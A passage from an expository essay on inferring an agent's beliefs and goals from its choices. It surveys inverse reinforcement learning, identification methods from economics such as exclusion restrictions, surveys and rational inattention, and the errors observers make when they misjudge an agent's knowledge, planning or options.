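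Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, a hand that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, but he has been betting as if he does. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up the hand. She calls. She may want money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. These explanations involve opposite goals and opposite beliefs, but both predict that she will call. Evidence about an agent's inner workings might distinguish between such explanations better than its behaviour does.

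If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We can't tell this from her call alone, and we could tell it from the code only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A human brain has no labelled variables. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without some way of translating brain states into beliefs and preferences. The recordings of foraging monkeys only partly solved this problem, because the researchers had to choose in advance which quantities the brain activity might represent.

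### Which systems have goals and beliefs?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining something's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. We can take this stance towards a person, a chess program or even a thermostat. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems the stance fits if all we know is how they respond to inputs. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

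McGregor and colleagues describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They then imagine an environment for the system, with a success signal that the system may not be able to see. The system counts as rational in that environment if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents the world the system supposedly believes it is in and what it is trying to do there. They call it a "teleo-environment" and regard its goal and belief components as hard to separate.

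Every system, even a rock, is rational in some teleo-environment, because we can choose one where success is equally likely whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system's policy is the only best one in some teleo-environment exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. For any such system, we can imagine a world in which a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. This resembles the greedy pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but the requirement to behave in exactly this way is in the system's supposed beliefs about the world instead of the reward function.

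A random policy can't be the only best policy, because it is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is the best possible, each policy in it must be equally good. The woman who takes her umbrella on 73 per cent of mornings would therefore count as indifferent between taking it and leaving it. Under the softmax rule, the same 73 per cent shows that she prefers taking it, and by how much. How an observer interprets randomness thus depends on the behavioural model. The theorem also assumes that the system can use any policy. A driver who can't remember which junctions they have already passed can't do so, and the only best policy for them can be a random one.

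McGregor and colleagues also show how a goal can distort the beliefs an observer infers. Suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it goes to place X, and if it fails, it goes to place Y, but it can't tell which place it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. A system that only wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who assumed that every success counted would conclude that the system thought it was probably in Y, even though it might be 90 per cent sure that it was in X.

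The framework provides no way to choose the best of the many possible interpretations. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it is ever useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does, and suspect that a better theory of limited reasoning would help rule out such beliefs. They also point out that "beliefs" in their sense leave out how an agent represents the facts. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both statements express the same fact about the jar.

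In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a Bayesian test for telling agents from other devices by their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues question whether this is possible even in principle, because any deterministic device is an ideal agent for some strange world. However, Orseau and colleagues' test starts with defined classes of agents and devices, so it can still work for an observer willing to rule out the strange worlds in advance.

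## Assumptions and experiments that separate beliefs from goals

Suppose a woman has two years left before she retires. Each year she either works or stays at home, and her household has either a low or a high income. She thinks that working this year raises the chance of a high income next year by some amount $q$. If her income is low now, and $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the log-odds that she works are

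$$\log\frac{P(\text{work})}{P(\text{home})} = r(\text{work},\text{low}) - r(\text{home},\text{low}) + q\,[V(\text{high}) - V(\text{low})]$$

where $V$ is the value of her final year.

In that final year she has no later income to think about, so her choice depends only on the rewards. Suppose the records of many such women show that 27 per cent of those on a low income and 88 per cent of those on a high one work in their final year, which correspond to log-odds of −1 and 2. A year earlier, half of those on a low income work, so the log-odds are 0. The prospect of a higher income must therefore add 1 to the log-odds, so $q\,[V(\text{high}) - V(\text{low})] = 1$. As with the umbrella, this gives the observer only the product of $q$ and the difference in value, not either one separately.

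One economist assumes that staying at home has a reward of 0 at either income. This makes $V(\text{low})$ equal to $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.31, and $V(\text{high})$ equal to $\log(1+e^{2})$, or 2.13, so $q$ is 0.55. Another economist finds from income records that working raises the chance by 0.2, and assumes that the women know this. The two values must then differ by 5, so staying at home must be worth 3.2 more on a high income than on a low one. Both accounts fit the choices perfectly, but if someone told the women the true figure, the first economist would expect the share who work to fall from 50 to 35 per cent, and the second would expect no change.

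These economists have chosen different parameterisations, which specify which features of the agent the observer fixes, which the observer estimates, and in what form. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that every observer must make such a choice, because behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function.

### Fixing a reward or a belief

Economists often set the reward for one reference action, such as staying at home, to zero in every state. This removes the free number per state that potential shaping leaves, so an observer who knows the agent's beliefs can find all the other rewards. If the observer has to infer the beliefs too, an error in the reference reward distorts the inferred beliefs. Suppose staying at home is really worth 1 more on a high income. The correct value of $q$ is then 0.36, and the first economist's 0.55 makes the women look much more hopeful than they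 are.

Data can sometimes replace the assumption. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) describes a study of the Texas electricity market by Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller. Because they knew each firm's generating costs, they could calculate the most profitable bids and compare them with the real ones. Large firms bid close to the best response to their rivals, while small firms missed profitable sales by offering too little power. Unusual costs could not explain this, since the costs were known, but the small firms might have misjudged their rivals or been unable to calculate a good bid. Hortaçsu and Puller interviewed traders and concluded that the small firms' bidding departments lacked strategic skill.

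Economists' second assumption is rational expectations, as in Rust's bus study. It eliminates every unknown belief, which lets the observer estimate rewards that would otherwise have to be assumed. The usual defence is that people learn from experience, including other people's. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1993 that this defence fails if the world changes between one generation and the next, or if the younger generation can't see everything that happened to the older one.

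Evidence from new markets supports Manski's point. After Britain deregulated its electricity market, firms' bids varied widely and changed often during the first year. The range then narrowed sharply, and after three years the bids were very stable. Demand and costs were stable throughout, so the researchers Aguirregabiria cites attributed the changes to firms learning about one another. An observer who assumed rational expectations would have been much more wrong in the first year than in the fourth.

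Simulations show how large the resulting errors can be. In *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) developed a method for estimating rewards and beliefs together. In the 2018 working-paper version, they simulated people with false beliefs and then estimated their rewards on the assumption that the beliefs were true. The three reward estimates were wrong by 27, 40 and 22 per cent, and raising the number of people from 300 to 2,500 didn't help. Their own method stayed close to the correct rewards, both in this case and when the simulated people's beliefs were true (rational expectations). In the second case, with 300 people, its standard errors were about 40 per cent larger than those of the method that assumed rational expectations.

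### A small family of beliefs

An observer can also limit how beliefs can differ from reality. With ten income levels and two actions, a full table of beliefs about next year's income has 180 free probabilities. The observer might instead assume that people exaggerate every effect of working by the same factor, and estimate only that factor. The action intent prior and the short parameter lists of inverse rational control are restrictions of this kind.

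*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) applies this approach to laboratory experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. The researchers observed only the participants' choices of cage A or cage B, not their beliefs. They fitted a model with four parameters, including $\sigma$, the scale of the random influences on choice. They show that the choices determine all four parameters, and therefore the beliefs, as long as $\sigma$ is above zero. Randomness helps because a person who always picks the more likely cage reveals only whether their probability for cage A is above or below a half. If the person sometimes picks the other cage, how often they do so shows how far their probability is from a half.

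If the assumed family of belief models leaves out the agent's real beliefs, the estimate can be precise but wrong. For example, a single exaggeration factor can't describe someone who exaggerates small effects and underestimates large ones. The method would still estimate one, and it would adjust the rewards to explain the behaviour that the factor couldn't.

### Choices that change as the end approaches

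In the retirement example, the final year revealed the rewards and the year before it revealed something about beliefs. An and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for decisions with a known end. They assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences, and that the agent's rewards and beliefs stay the same from year to year. What changes is the value of the future, since less of it remains. If $a^0$ is the reference action and $\Delta$ means the change since the previous year, then

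$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a^0 \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a^0)\right] \Delta V_{t+1}(s')$$

The rewards cancel because they are the same in both years. The values are still unknown, but this year's values depend on next year's through the same beliefs. Each extra year therefore adds equations but no new beliefs to solve for, until the equations have only one solution.

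The observer still needs to know some beliefs in advance. With $J$ states, the method needs $2J$ consecutive years of choices if the observer knows what the agent expects from the reference action in only one state, but $J+1$ years are enough if the observer knows this for every state. Seeing the final year reduces these requirements to $2J-2$ and $J-1$. After finding the beliefs, the method finds the rewards by setting the reference action's reward to zero.

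When a decision problem has no final period, behaviour doesn't change from year to year, so An and colleagues get the variation they need from a second state variable, such as a measure of the wider economy. The agent must understand how this variable moves, it must move independently of the first, and the reward must be linear in it. Comparing the agent's choices at three evenly spaced values of the new variable then cancels the rewards. The observer must also know everything the agent expects from the reference action. In effect, the method assumes rational expectations about some things to infer the agent's beliefs about others.

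They applied the version with a known end to a sample of 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60, with household income divided into three levels. They assumed that high-income households in which the wife worked had accurate expectations. About 92 per cent of middle-income households in which the wife worked were still in the middle bracket a year later, but the estimates imply that these households put the chance of that at only 56 per cent. With accurate expectations, women on low and middle incomes would have been slightly more likely to work, and those on high incomes about 6 per cent less likely.

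These beliefs are implausible. The middle bracket ran from 17,000 to 150,000 dollars, and the estimates imply that households in it believed they had a 20 per cent chance of exceeding 150,000 the next year, when about 1 per cent did. The method attributes every change in behaviour with age to the approach of retirement. If women in their fifties find work more tiring each year, their rewards are changing, but the method would attribute the effect to strange beliefs. A survey of the same households could have checked this.

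*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) instead uses changes in choices over time to estimate impatience. In its model, a person discounts rewards $k$ periods away by $\beta\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor and a $\beta$ below 1 gives extra weight to the present. The method recovers both $\beta$ and $\delta$, but assumes the person knows the real dynamics. A woman who works less as retirement approaches could therefore appear to misjudge her future income under one method and to be impatient under the other.

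### A variable that affects beliefs but not payoffs

A burger chain is deciding whether to open in a town where its rival might open too. Let $B$ be the probability the chain gives to the rival opening, $a$ the value of opening alone, and $d$ the drop in that value if the rival also opens. The log-odds that the chain opens are $a - dB$, and the observer doesn't know $a$, $d$ or $B$.

Suppose that the rival is more likely to open in towns close to its existing restaurants, and that distance from those restaurants has no other effect on the chain's profits. If the chain behaves differently in towns at different distances, it must be because of what it expects the rival to do. Economists call this assumption about distance an exclusion restriction, because it excludes distance from the chain's payoffs.

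| Towns | Log-odds that the chain opens | Real chance that the rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the rival's restaurants | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| A little farther away | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Far away | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the observer also knows that the chain judges its rival correctly in the two nearer groups of towns. Between those groups, $B$ falls by 0.2 and the log-odds rise by 0.6, so $d$ is 3 and $a$ is 2. In the distant towns, $2 - 3B = 0.8$, so the chain must think there is a 40 per cent chance of the rival opening, four times the real figure. If the observer instead assumed correct beliefs everywhere, no straight line would fit all three rows. The least-squares line has $d$ at about 1.6, which underestimates the harm from competition by nearly half.

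*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) proved a general version of this result. The exclusion restriction alone lets an observer test whether a firm's beliefs about its rivals are correct. If the observer also knows the firm's beliefs at two values of the excluded variable, the firm's choices determine its beliefs at all its other values and give some information about payoffs.

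Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied the method to McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of the British fast-food industry. When McDonald's decided whether to open another restaurant in an area, it was sensitive to how many Burger King already had there. Burger King's decisions hardly responded to the number of McDonald's restaurants, which standard models of competition between firms with correct beliefs can't explain. The researchers assumed that the rival's existing restaurants had no direct effect on a firm's profits from the decision, and that each firm had correct beliefs about its rival in areas near those restaurants. They allowed the firms to have any beliefs about areas farther away.

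The estimates showed significant evidence of biased beliefs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), a survey of the field, attributes these beliefs to Burger King. When Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that both firms had correct beliefs, the estimated effect of competition shrank substantially, as in the example. If a firm ignores a competitor because it doesn't expect the competitor to act, an observer who assumes the firm does expect the competitor to act will conclude that competition hardly matters.

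The conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction. Suppose distant towns in the example have fewer customers, which lowers the chain's profits there by 0.9. A chain with the correct belief of 0.1 would then have log-odds of 2 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.8, the same as in the table. Similarly, Burger King might have taken a successful McDonald's as a sign that people in the area liked burgers. The existing restaurants would then have changed the profits Burger King expected, as well as its beliefs about what McDonald's would do next.

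### When finding out takes effort

People can also decide how much to find out before they choose. In models of rational inattention, a person starts with a prior over the payoffs and pays for information, at a cost $\lambda$ per unit. If $v_a$ is the real payoff of option $a$, the best strategy leads to a modified softmax rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v) = \frac{P_0(a)\exp(v_a/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} P_0(a')\exp(v_{a'}/\lambda)}$$

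Here $P_0(a)$ is how often the person expects to choose $a$ overall, which depends on the prior. Suppose a man expects to eat lunch at restaurant A on 80 per cent of days because he thinks it is usually better than B. Today B is better by 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. The log-odds of his choosing A are log 4 − 1, or 0.39, so he still goes there with probability 0.60. An observer using the ordinary softmax rule would conclude that he prefers today's menu at A.

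Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention*, examine what an observer can learn from such choices. They split the payoffs, the prior and the cost of information into parts that vary with recorded facts, such as prices, and parts that may vary between people for unrecorded reasons. Their strongest results apply when the observer knows that the prior is correct. But even if the prior may be wrong, the observer can recover the parts that depend on recorded facts, provided those facts vary enough.

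If people differ only in ways the observer has recorded, their choices determine the whole prior without any assumption about its shape. But real populations nearly always have unrecorded differences. To recover the whole prior then, the observer also has to assume that it isn't too far from the real distribution of payoffs, which is a weaker form of rational expectations.

### Changing the world or the stakes

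Another approach is to watch the same agent in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show when this removes the ambiguity in the reward function. In one environment, potential shaping leaves the value of every state free. In two environments with the same reward function, the values chosen for each environment have to give the same rewards. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives

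$$\log\pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p_1(s' \mid s,a)V_1(s') = \log\pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p_2(s' \mid s,a)V_2(s')$$

for every state and action. With 10 states and two actions, the observer has 20 equations for 20 unknown values. If the dynamics differ enough, these determine the reward function except for a constant, which never affects behaviour. Observing the agent under two discount factors can have the same effect. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two or three environments, and a negative result for worlds that contain something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine, but if nothing they do makes it sunnier, a reward for sunshine changes none of their choices.

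Cao and colleagues assume that the agent plans with the real dynamics in each environment, so the agent has to know when the dynamics change. Suppose a man wakes each morning with a headache coming on, and can take a bitter tablet that is certain to prevent it. If the headache is worth $-h$ to him and the taste $-c$, the log-odds that he takes the tablet are $h - c$. He takes it on 73 per cent of mornings, so $h - c = 1$. His pharmacy then switches to a brand that works half the time. If he knows this, the log-odds become $0.5h - c$. He now takes the tablet on half of mornings, so $0.5h - c = 0$, and the observer can work out that $h$ is 2 and $c$ is 1.

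If nobody tells him about the new brand, he goes on taking the tablet on 73 per cent of mornings. An observer who assumes that he knows must solve $h - c = 1$ and $0.5h - c = 1$, which gives $h = 0$ and $c = -1$. The observer would wrongly conclude that the man doesn't mind headaches and enjoys the taste of the tablet. Changing the environment without the agent's knowledge can therefore be worse than leaving it alone, because the observer gets a definite wrong answer instead of an ambiguous one.

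An observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can't separate them from its goals by adding more environments, since each environment adds a new set of unknown beliefs. It helps if the beliefs stay the same while something else changes. Reddy and colleagues did this by giving the same user several tasks with known rewards.

An experimenter can also change the stakes by amounts that both the experimenter and the agent know. In *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, Duraj (2018) considers an employer who hires candidates from one group more often than equally able candidates from another. The employer may underestimate the second group or dislike hiring from it. Duraj gives conditions under which an analyst can tell false beliefs from tastes, using the employer's choices from varied sets of options and records of how the hires turned out.

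Suppose a successful hire is worth 4 to the employer and an unsuccessful one −2, and that half of the candidates in each group would succeed. The employer is right about the first group, so the log-odds of hiring from it are 1, the expected value of a hire. The log-odds for the second group are −1. The employer may think that only one in six of the second group would succeed, or may know the true rate but place 2 less value on every hire from that group. A subsidy worth 2 to the employer for each successful hire would distinguish these explanations. It would raise the second group's hiring rate from 27 to 50 per cent if the employer knows the true success rate, but only to 34 per cent if the employer underestimates it and so expects to collect the subsidy rarely.

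This experiment works because the subsidy depends on success while the employer's dislike does not. It assumes that the subsidy is worth the same to the employer whichever group the new worker comes from. The experimenter can't check this assumption from hiring decisions alone.

### Asking people what they expect

The simplest way to find out what the woman nearing retirement believes is to ask her. She might put the chance of a high income next year at 60 per cent if she works and 5 per cent if she doesn't. Then $q$ is 0.55, and researchers can use her choices to estimate her rewards. Manski reviewed the case for such questions in a 2004 article, *Measuring Expectations*. *Expectation, Anticipation, and Identification*, a thesis on decisions in old age, explains that researchers use the answers both to relax assumptions about beliefs and to check them.

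Wang (2014), in *Dynamic Implications of Subjective Expectations*, combined data on adults' smoking choices with their survey answers about how long they expected to live. In judging their chances of survival, people gave less weight to smoking and their current health than mortality records justify, and more weight to factors such as how long their parents had lived. A model with rational expectations assumes that smokers know the real risk and accept it, which makes them look careless about their health and their future. When the model used the surveyed beliefs instead, its estimates of how much smokers cared about both were higher.

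Researchers can also test stated beliefs by how well they predict behaviour. Gan, Gong and colleagues (2004), in *Subjective Mortality Risk and Bequests*, fitted a model of saving to data on elderly Americans. The model predicted out-of-sample wealth better when it used people's own survival estimates than when it used standard life tables. These estimates therefore contained information about whatever guided people's saving, though better prediction doesn't show that each person acted on the exact number they gave.

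People may round their answers, say "50 per cent" when they have no idea, or give an opinion they forget when they decide. A model also requires data on what the person expects from actions they didn't take, which few surveys collect. An and colleagues add that nobody can question the people in historical records.

A few survey answers may still be enough when combined with data on choices. An earlier version of *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* notes that surveys could supply the beliefs its method needs to know, so that it would not have to assume firms are right about some markets. Surveys can also show where it is reasonable to assume that beliefs are accurate. Research cited by An and colleagues found that people's survival estimates differed substantially from official statistics over much of their lives but matched them at about age 68.

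### Naming the biases or learning them

So far we have assumed that the agent plans well, given its beliefs. Psychologists have described many ways in which people don't, and an observer can include some of these in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. The observer considers combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, simulates how a person with each combination would plan, and uses Bayes' rule to compare them.

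Suppose a man values a doughnut at 6 and a vegetarian meal at 10, and divides the value of anything $d$ minutes away by $1+d$. When he is at home, the doughnut is five minutes away and worth 1 to him, and the meal is seven minutes away and worth 1.25, so he sets out for the café that serves the meal. His route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, now two minutes away, is worth 3.3, so he goes in.

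An observer whose model leaves out hyperbolic discounting would conclude that he prefers doughnuts. That conclusion looks doubtful if another doughnut shop is four minutes from his home in the opposite direction, because someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. But he may have thought that shop was closed. Each bias the observer allows for adds possible explanations, so the observer needs more varied behaviour to choose among them.

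Evans and colleagues also asked volunteers to infer preferences from the same kinds of choices. Like the model, the volunteers explained some choices as systematic departures from the best plan. This suggests that people make similar assumptions about one another, but not that the assumptions are right.

Hyperbolic discounting also involves beliefs, because the man may or may not foresee that he will give in. If he is naive, he expects to walk past the shop, whereas if he is sophisticated, he may take a longer route to avoid it. Tsubota has to assume that people are fully sophisticated, because the choices don't reveal what they expect their future selves to do.

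A bias that the observer knows about can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one they prefer. An observer who didn't know about the optimism would misread the move.

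Listing biases in advance leaves out any that researchers haven't thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from data instead. They simulated people with various biases moving through grid worlds, including some who overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. They then trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. The network was a differentiable planner, meaning that training can adjust how it plans.

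To get around the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way on every task. In one version, the observer knew the rewards for some tasks, trained a planning network on those, and used it to infer the rewards for the rest. In the other, the observer knew none of the rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. The network therefore started out as a good planner, and training adjusted both its planning and the estimated rewards to match the person's behaviour.

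Learning how people planned could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the loss of accuracy may now be smaller. Methods with better networks would still need known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality, because that requirement comes from the theorem.

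Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, offer a framework for choosing such combinations. They divide the agent's parameters into a normative part, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, which the observer fixes, and a descriptive part, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, which the observer estimates. A planner $F$ turns both parts into behaviour, and an inverse planner $G$ works back from the observed behaviour $\phi$:

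$$\hat\theta_{\text{desc}} = G(\phi,\theta_{\text{norm}}), \qquad \hat\phi = F(\theta_{\text{norm}},\hat\theta_{\text{desc}})$$

Any feature of the agent can go in either part, including its reward function, its internal dynamics and the way it revises its beliefs. Writing down the two lists makes the differences between methods easy to see:

| Method | The observer fixes | The observer estimates |
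|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Discount factor, the reference action's reward, some beliefs | Other rewards and beliefs |
| Tsubota | All beliefs about the dynamics | Rewards, discount factor, present bias |
| Aguirregabiria and Magesan | Beliefs about the rival near its existing restaurants | Beliefs elsewhere, the effect of competition |
| Cao and colleagues | Discount factor, all beliefs about the dynamics | Rewards |
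| Evans and colleagues | Which biases are possible | Preferences, beliefs, biases |
| Shah and colleagues | Some rewards, or near-optimal planning | Other rewards, the way the person plans |

Jarrett and colleagues are especially interested in comparing people, such as doctors who treat similar patients differently. An observer who assumes that two doctors have the same reward function, and estimates how optimistic each one is, will attribute any difference in treatment to their beliefs. The observer could instead assume that they have the same beliefs and estimate their rewards, and would then attribute the same difference to their values.

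They describe the reconstructed behaviour $\hat\phi$ as a projection of the real behaviour onto the set of behaviours that the chosen parameters can produce. If neither doctor fits the model, the method still returns a level of optimism for each of them, and we can't tell from that number alone that the model doesn't fit.

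## What is inferred when the assumed agent is not the real one

Whatever an observer's model leaves out still affects the agent's behaviour, so its effects end up in the quantities that the observer estimates. In the simplest case, the log-odds of an action are $x + y$, where $x$ is the quantity the observer wants to know and $y$ is everything else. An observer who assumes that the rest comes to $\tilde y$ will estimate

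$$\tilde x = x + (y - \tilde y)$$

The whole error in the assumption about the agent passes into the estimate, and the model still fits the data perfectly. The error goes into whatever the observer left free to vary, which may be the agent's preferences, its beliefs or the amount of randomness in its choices.

### Misjudging what the agent knows

In the example of the closed café, the observer assumed that the woman knew it was shut, and so attributed her trip to a liking for walks instead of a false belief that the café was open. Once she learns the opening hours, she will stay at home in the evening, but the observer will wrongly expect her to keep setting out.

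The same thing happens with the ineffective drug that Steinhardt and Evans mention. Suppose a man thinks a pill relieves his back pain. He values the relief at 3 and the price and trouble of taking the pill at −2, so the log-odds that he takes it are 1. An observer who assumes the man knows the pill doesn't relieve pain must attribute the 3 to something else. If the pill's only real effect is drowsiness, the observer will conclude that the man values drowsiness at 3. A doctor who relied on this estimate might prescribe a stronger sedative instead of the effective painkiller the man wants.

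An agent can also know more than the observer thinks. A driver who hears about an accident on the radio may leave the motorway early, and an observer who missed the broadcast may infer that she dislikes motorways.

A POMDP allows for limited information but still assumes perfect memory. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who keeps forgetting passwords and having to reset them. An observer who models this person with a POMDP might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. Learning causes a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that allow for uncertain or biased people assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Under that assumption, someone new to a town who eats at three bad restaurants before finding a good one seems to like all four.

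### Misjudging how the agent plans

Steinhardt and Evans described a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for a reward of −1, or relax, for a reward of 0. Finishing the task brings a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose that $R$ is 2.4, that it arrives the day after she works, and that she divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. If we ignore the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every day until the ninth, when she can't put it off any longer and works because 0.2 is better than nothing.

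A perfect planner would do the task on the first day or not at all, because delay brings a small penalty and no benefit. Steinhardt and Evans used Bayesian inference to estimate $R$ from Alice's choices under two models. In the "optimal" model, she planned perfectly apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The "possibly discounting" model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength.

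After watching Alice relax for six days, an observer who assumes she is optimal would be very confident that $R$ is less than 1, meaning that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. An observer whose model allows for the possibility that she discounts would never become confident of that.

When Alice finally does the work, the optimal model's estimate of $R$ jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day. The model can fit eight days of waiting followed by a day of work only if her choices are very noisy, and noisy choices reveal little about what she wants. The model is now wrong about how random she is instead of about her goals. An observer using it would be confidently wrong about her goals on the sixth day and would have learned almost nothing about them by the end. Steinhardt and Evans note that a more distant deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

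### Goals that lie beyond the record

Suppose a woman spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who knows her goal could be right on all 100, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that small errors about how the task leads to the goal could reduce that to fewer than 99.

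The same thing can happen when observers compare likelihoods. Suppose the first observer gives the boring task a probability of 0.99 every day. The log-likelihood of the record is then 99 log 0.99 + log 0.01, or about −5.6. The second observer has her goal right but some of the details wrong, and gives a probability of 0.94 to what she actually does each day, including day 100. That comes to 100 log 0.94, or about −6.2, so the wrong explanation has the higher likelihood. Its failure on day 100 lowers its log-likelihood by only 4.6, because the likelihood doesn't weight days by how much they reveal about her goal.

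Many records leave out day 100. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student whose online activity shows her reading course notes on most days, but doesn't show her taking the exam or getting an internship because of her results. Other data sets contain short snapshots of many people, so they don't show any one person's whole plan.

People study for an exam differently from how they read for fun, so an observer who understood the goal might predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but they cite a case in which models with a better theory behind them predicted less accurately. Linguists describe sentences as having a tree-like structure, yet language models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models built around it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the structure matters only in uncommon cases, which have little effect on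 average accuracy. This case is only an analogy for predicting people's behaviour.

The mistake becomes visible when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the observer who thinks the woman enjoys boring tasks will expect her to keep doing them. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions that seem closely tied to the reward function, but the observer then needs some idea in advance of which predictions those are.

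A model can predict someone's behaviour correctly, even in new circumstances, and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts this correctly, but he may be in denial about the harm or convinced that he would relapse whatever he tried. An assistant that offered him cigarettes because it predicted his behaviour accurately would not be helping him.

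### Options the agent never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the agent could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she doesn't notice it. An observer who assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

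As with the closed café, watching her buy the same pack repeatedly would only make the observer more confident, even though she has never compared it with the other one.

Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice set" for the options a person actually chooses among. In their experiments, a simulated person showed a robot a route across a grid with lava and a goal. The robot had the right value for reaching the goal, but had to estimate how much the person minded lava and taking longer. The researchers varied both the person's choice set and the one the robot assumed. They then measured regret, how much less true reward the robot collected than it would have with the correct choice set.

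| Routes the robot assumes the person considered | Where the best route is | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Too many | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Too many | Only in the robot's set | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | Only in the robot's set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors didn't change how well the robot did. With 24 trials per row, the first three averages are too small to distinguish from zero. When the person has already picked the best route, the robot does little harm by imagining that she rejected some others, because she would have rejected them anyway. Freedman and colleagues prove that if her choice would be the same from either set, swapping the two sets changes the sign of the regret but not its size, so the expected regret is zero if both arrangements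 are equally likely.

A few cases of very high regret account for most of the average in the last row, where the highest regret was 24.7. These cases can occur when the person's route is the worst one in the robot's set. Suppose she can choose only between two long routes through a lot of lava, and picks the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains that route and several shorter, safer ones, the robot infers that she wants long journeys and lava, when in fact she wants to avoid both.

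Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options, since a large set is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. In their own shopping example, however, the observer assumed too many options, and the pack the shopper bought was still the worst of them.

Sometimes an agent does not choose its behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him in the cockpit. Software that labels the blow as an action treats it as evidence of what he values. Whoever wrote the software has already decided that a reflex counts as an action, which philosophers and neuroscientists might dispute.

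### Simulating people with known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known rewards and biases so that they could check each inference. They altered the Bellman equation for a perfect planner one part at a time.

| Part of the calculation | Biases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Random errors, as in the softmax rule |
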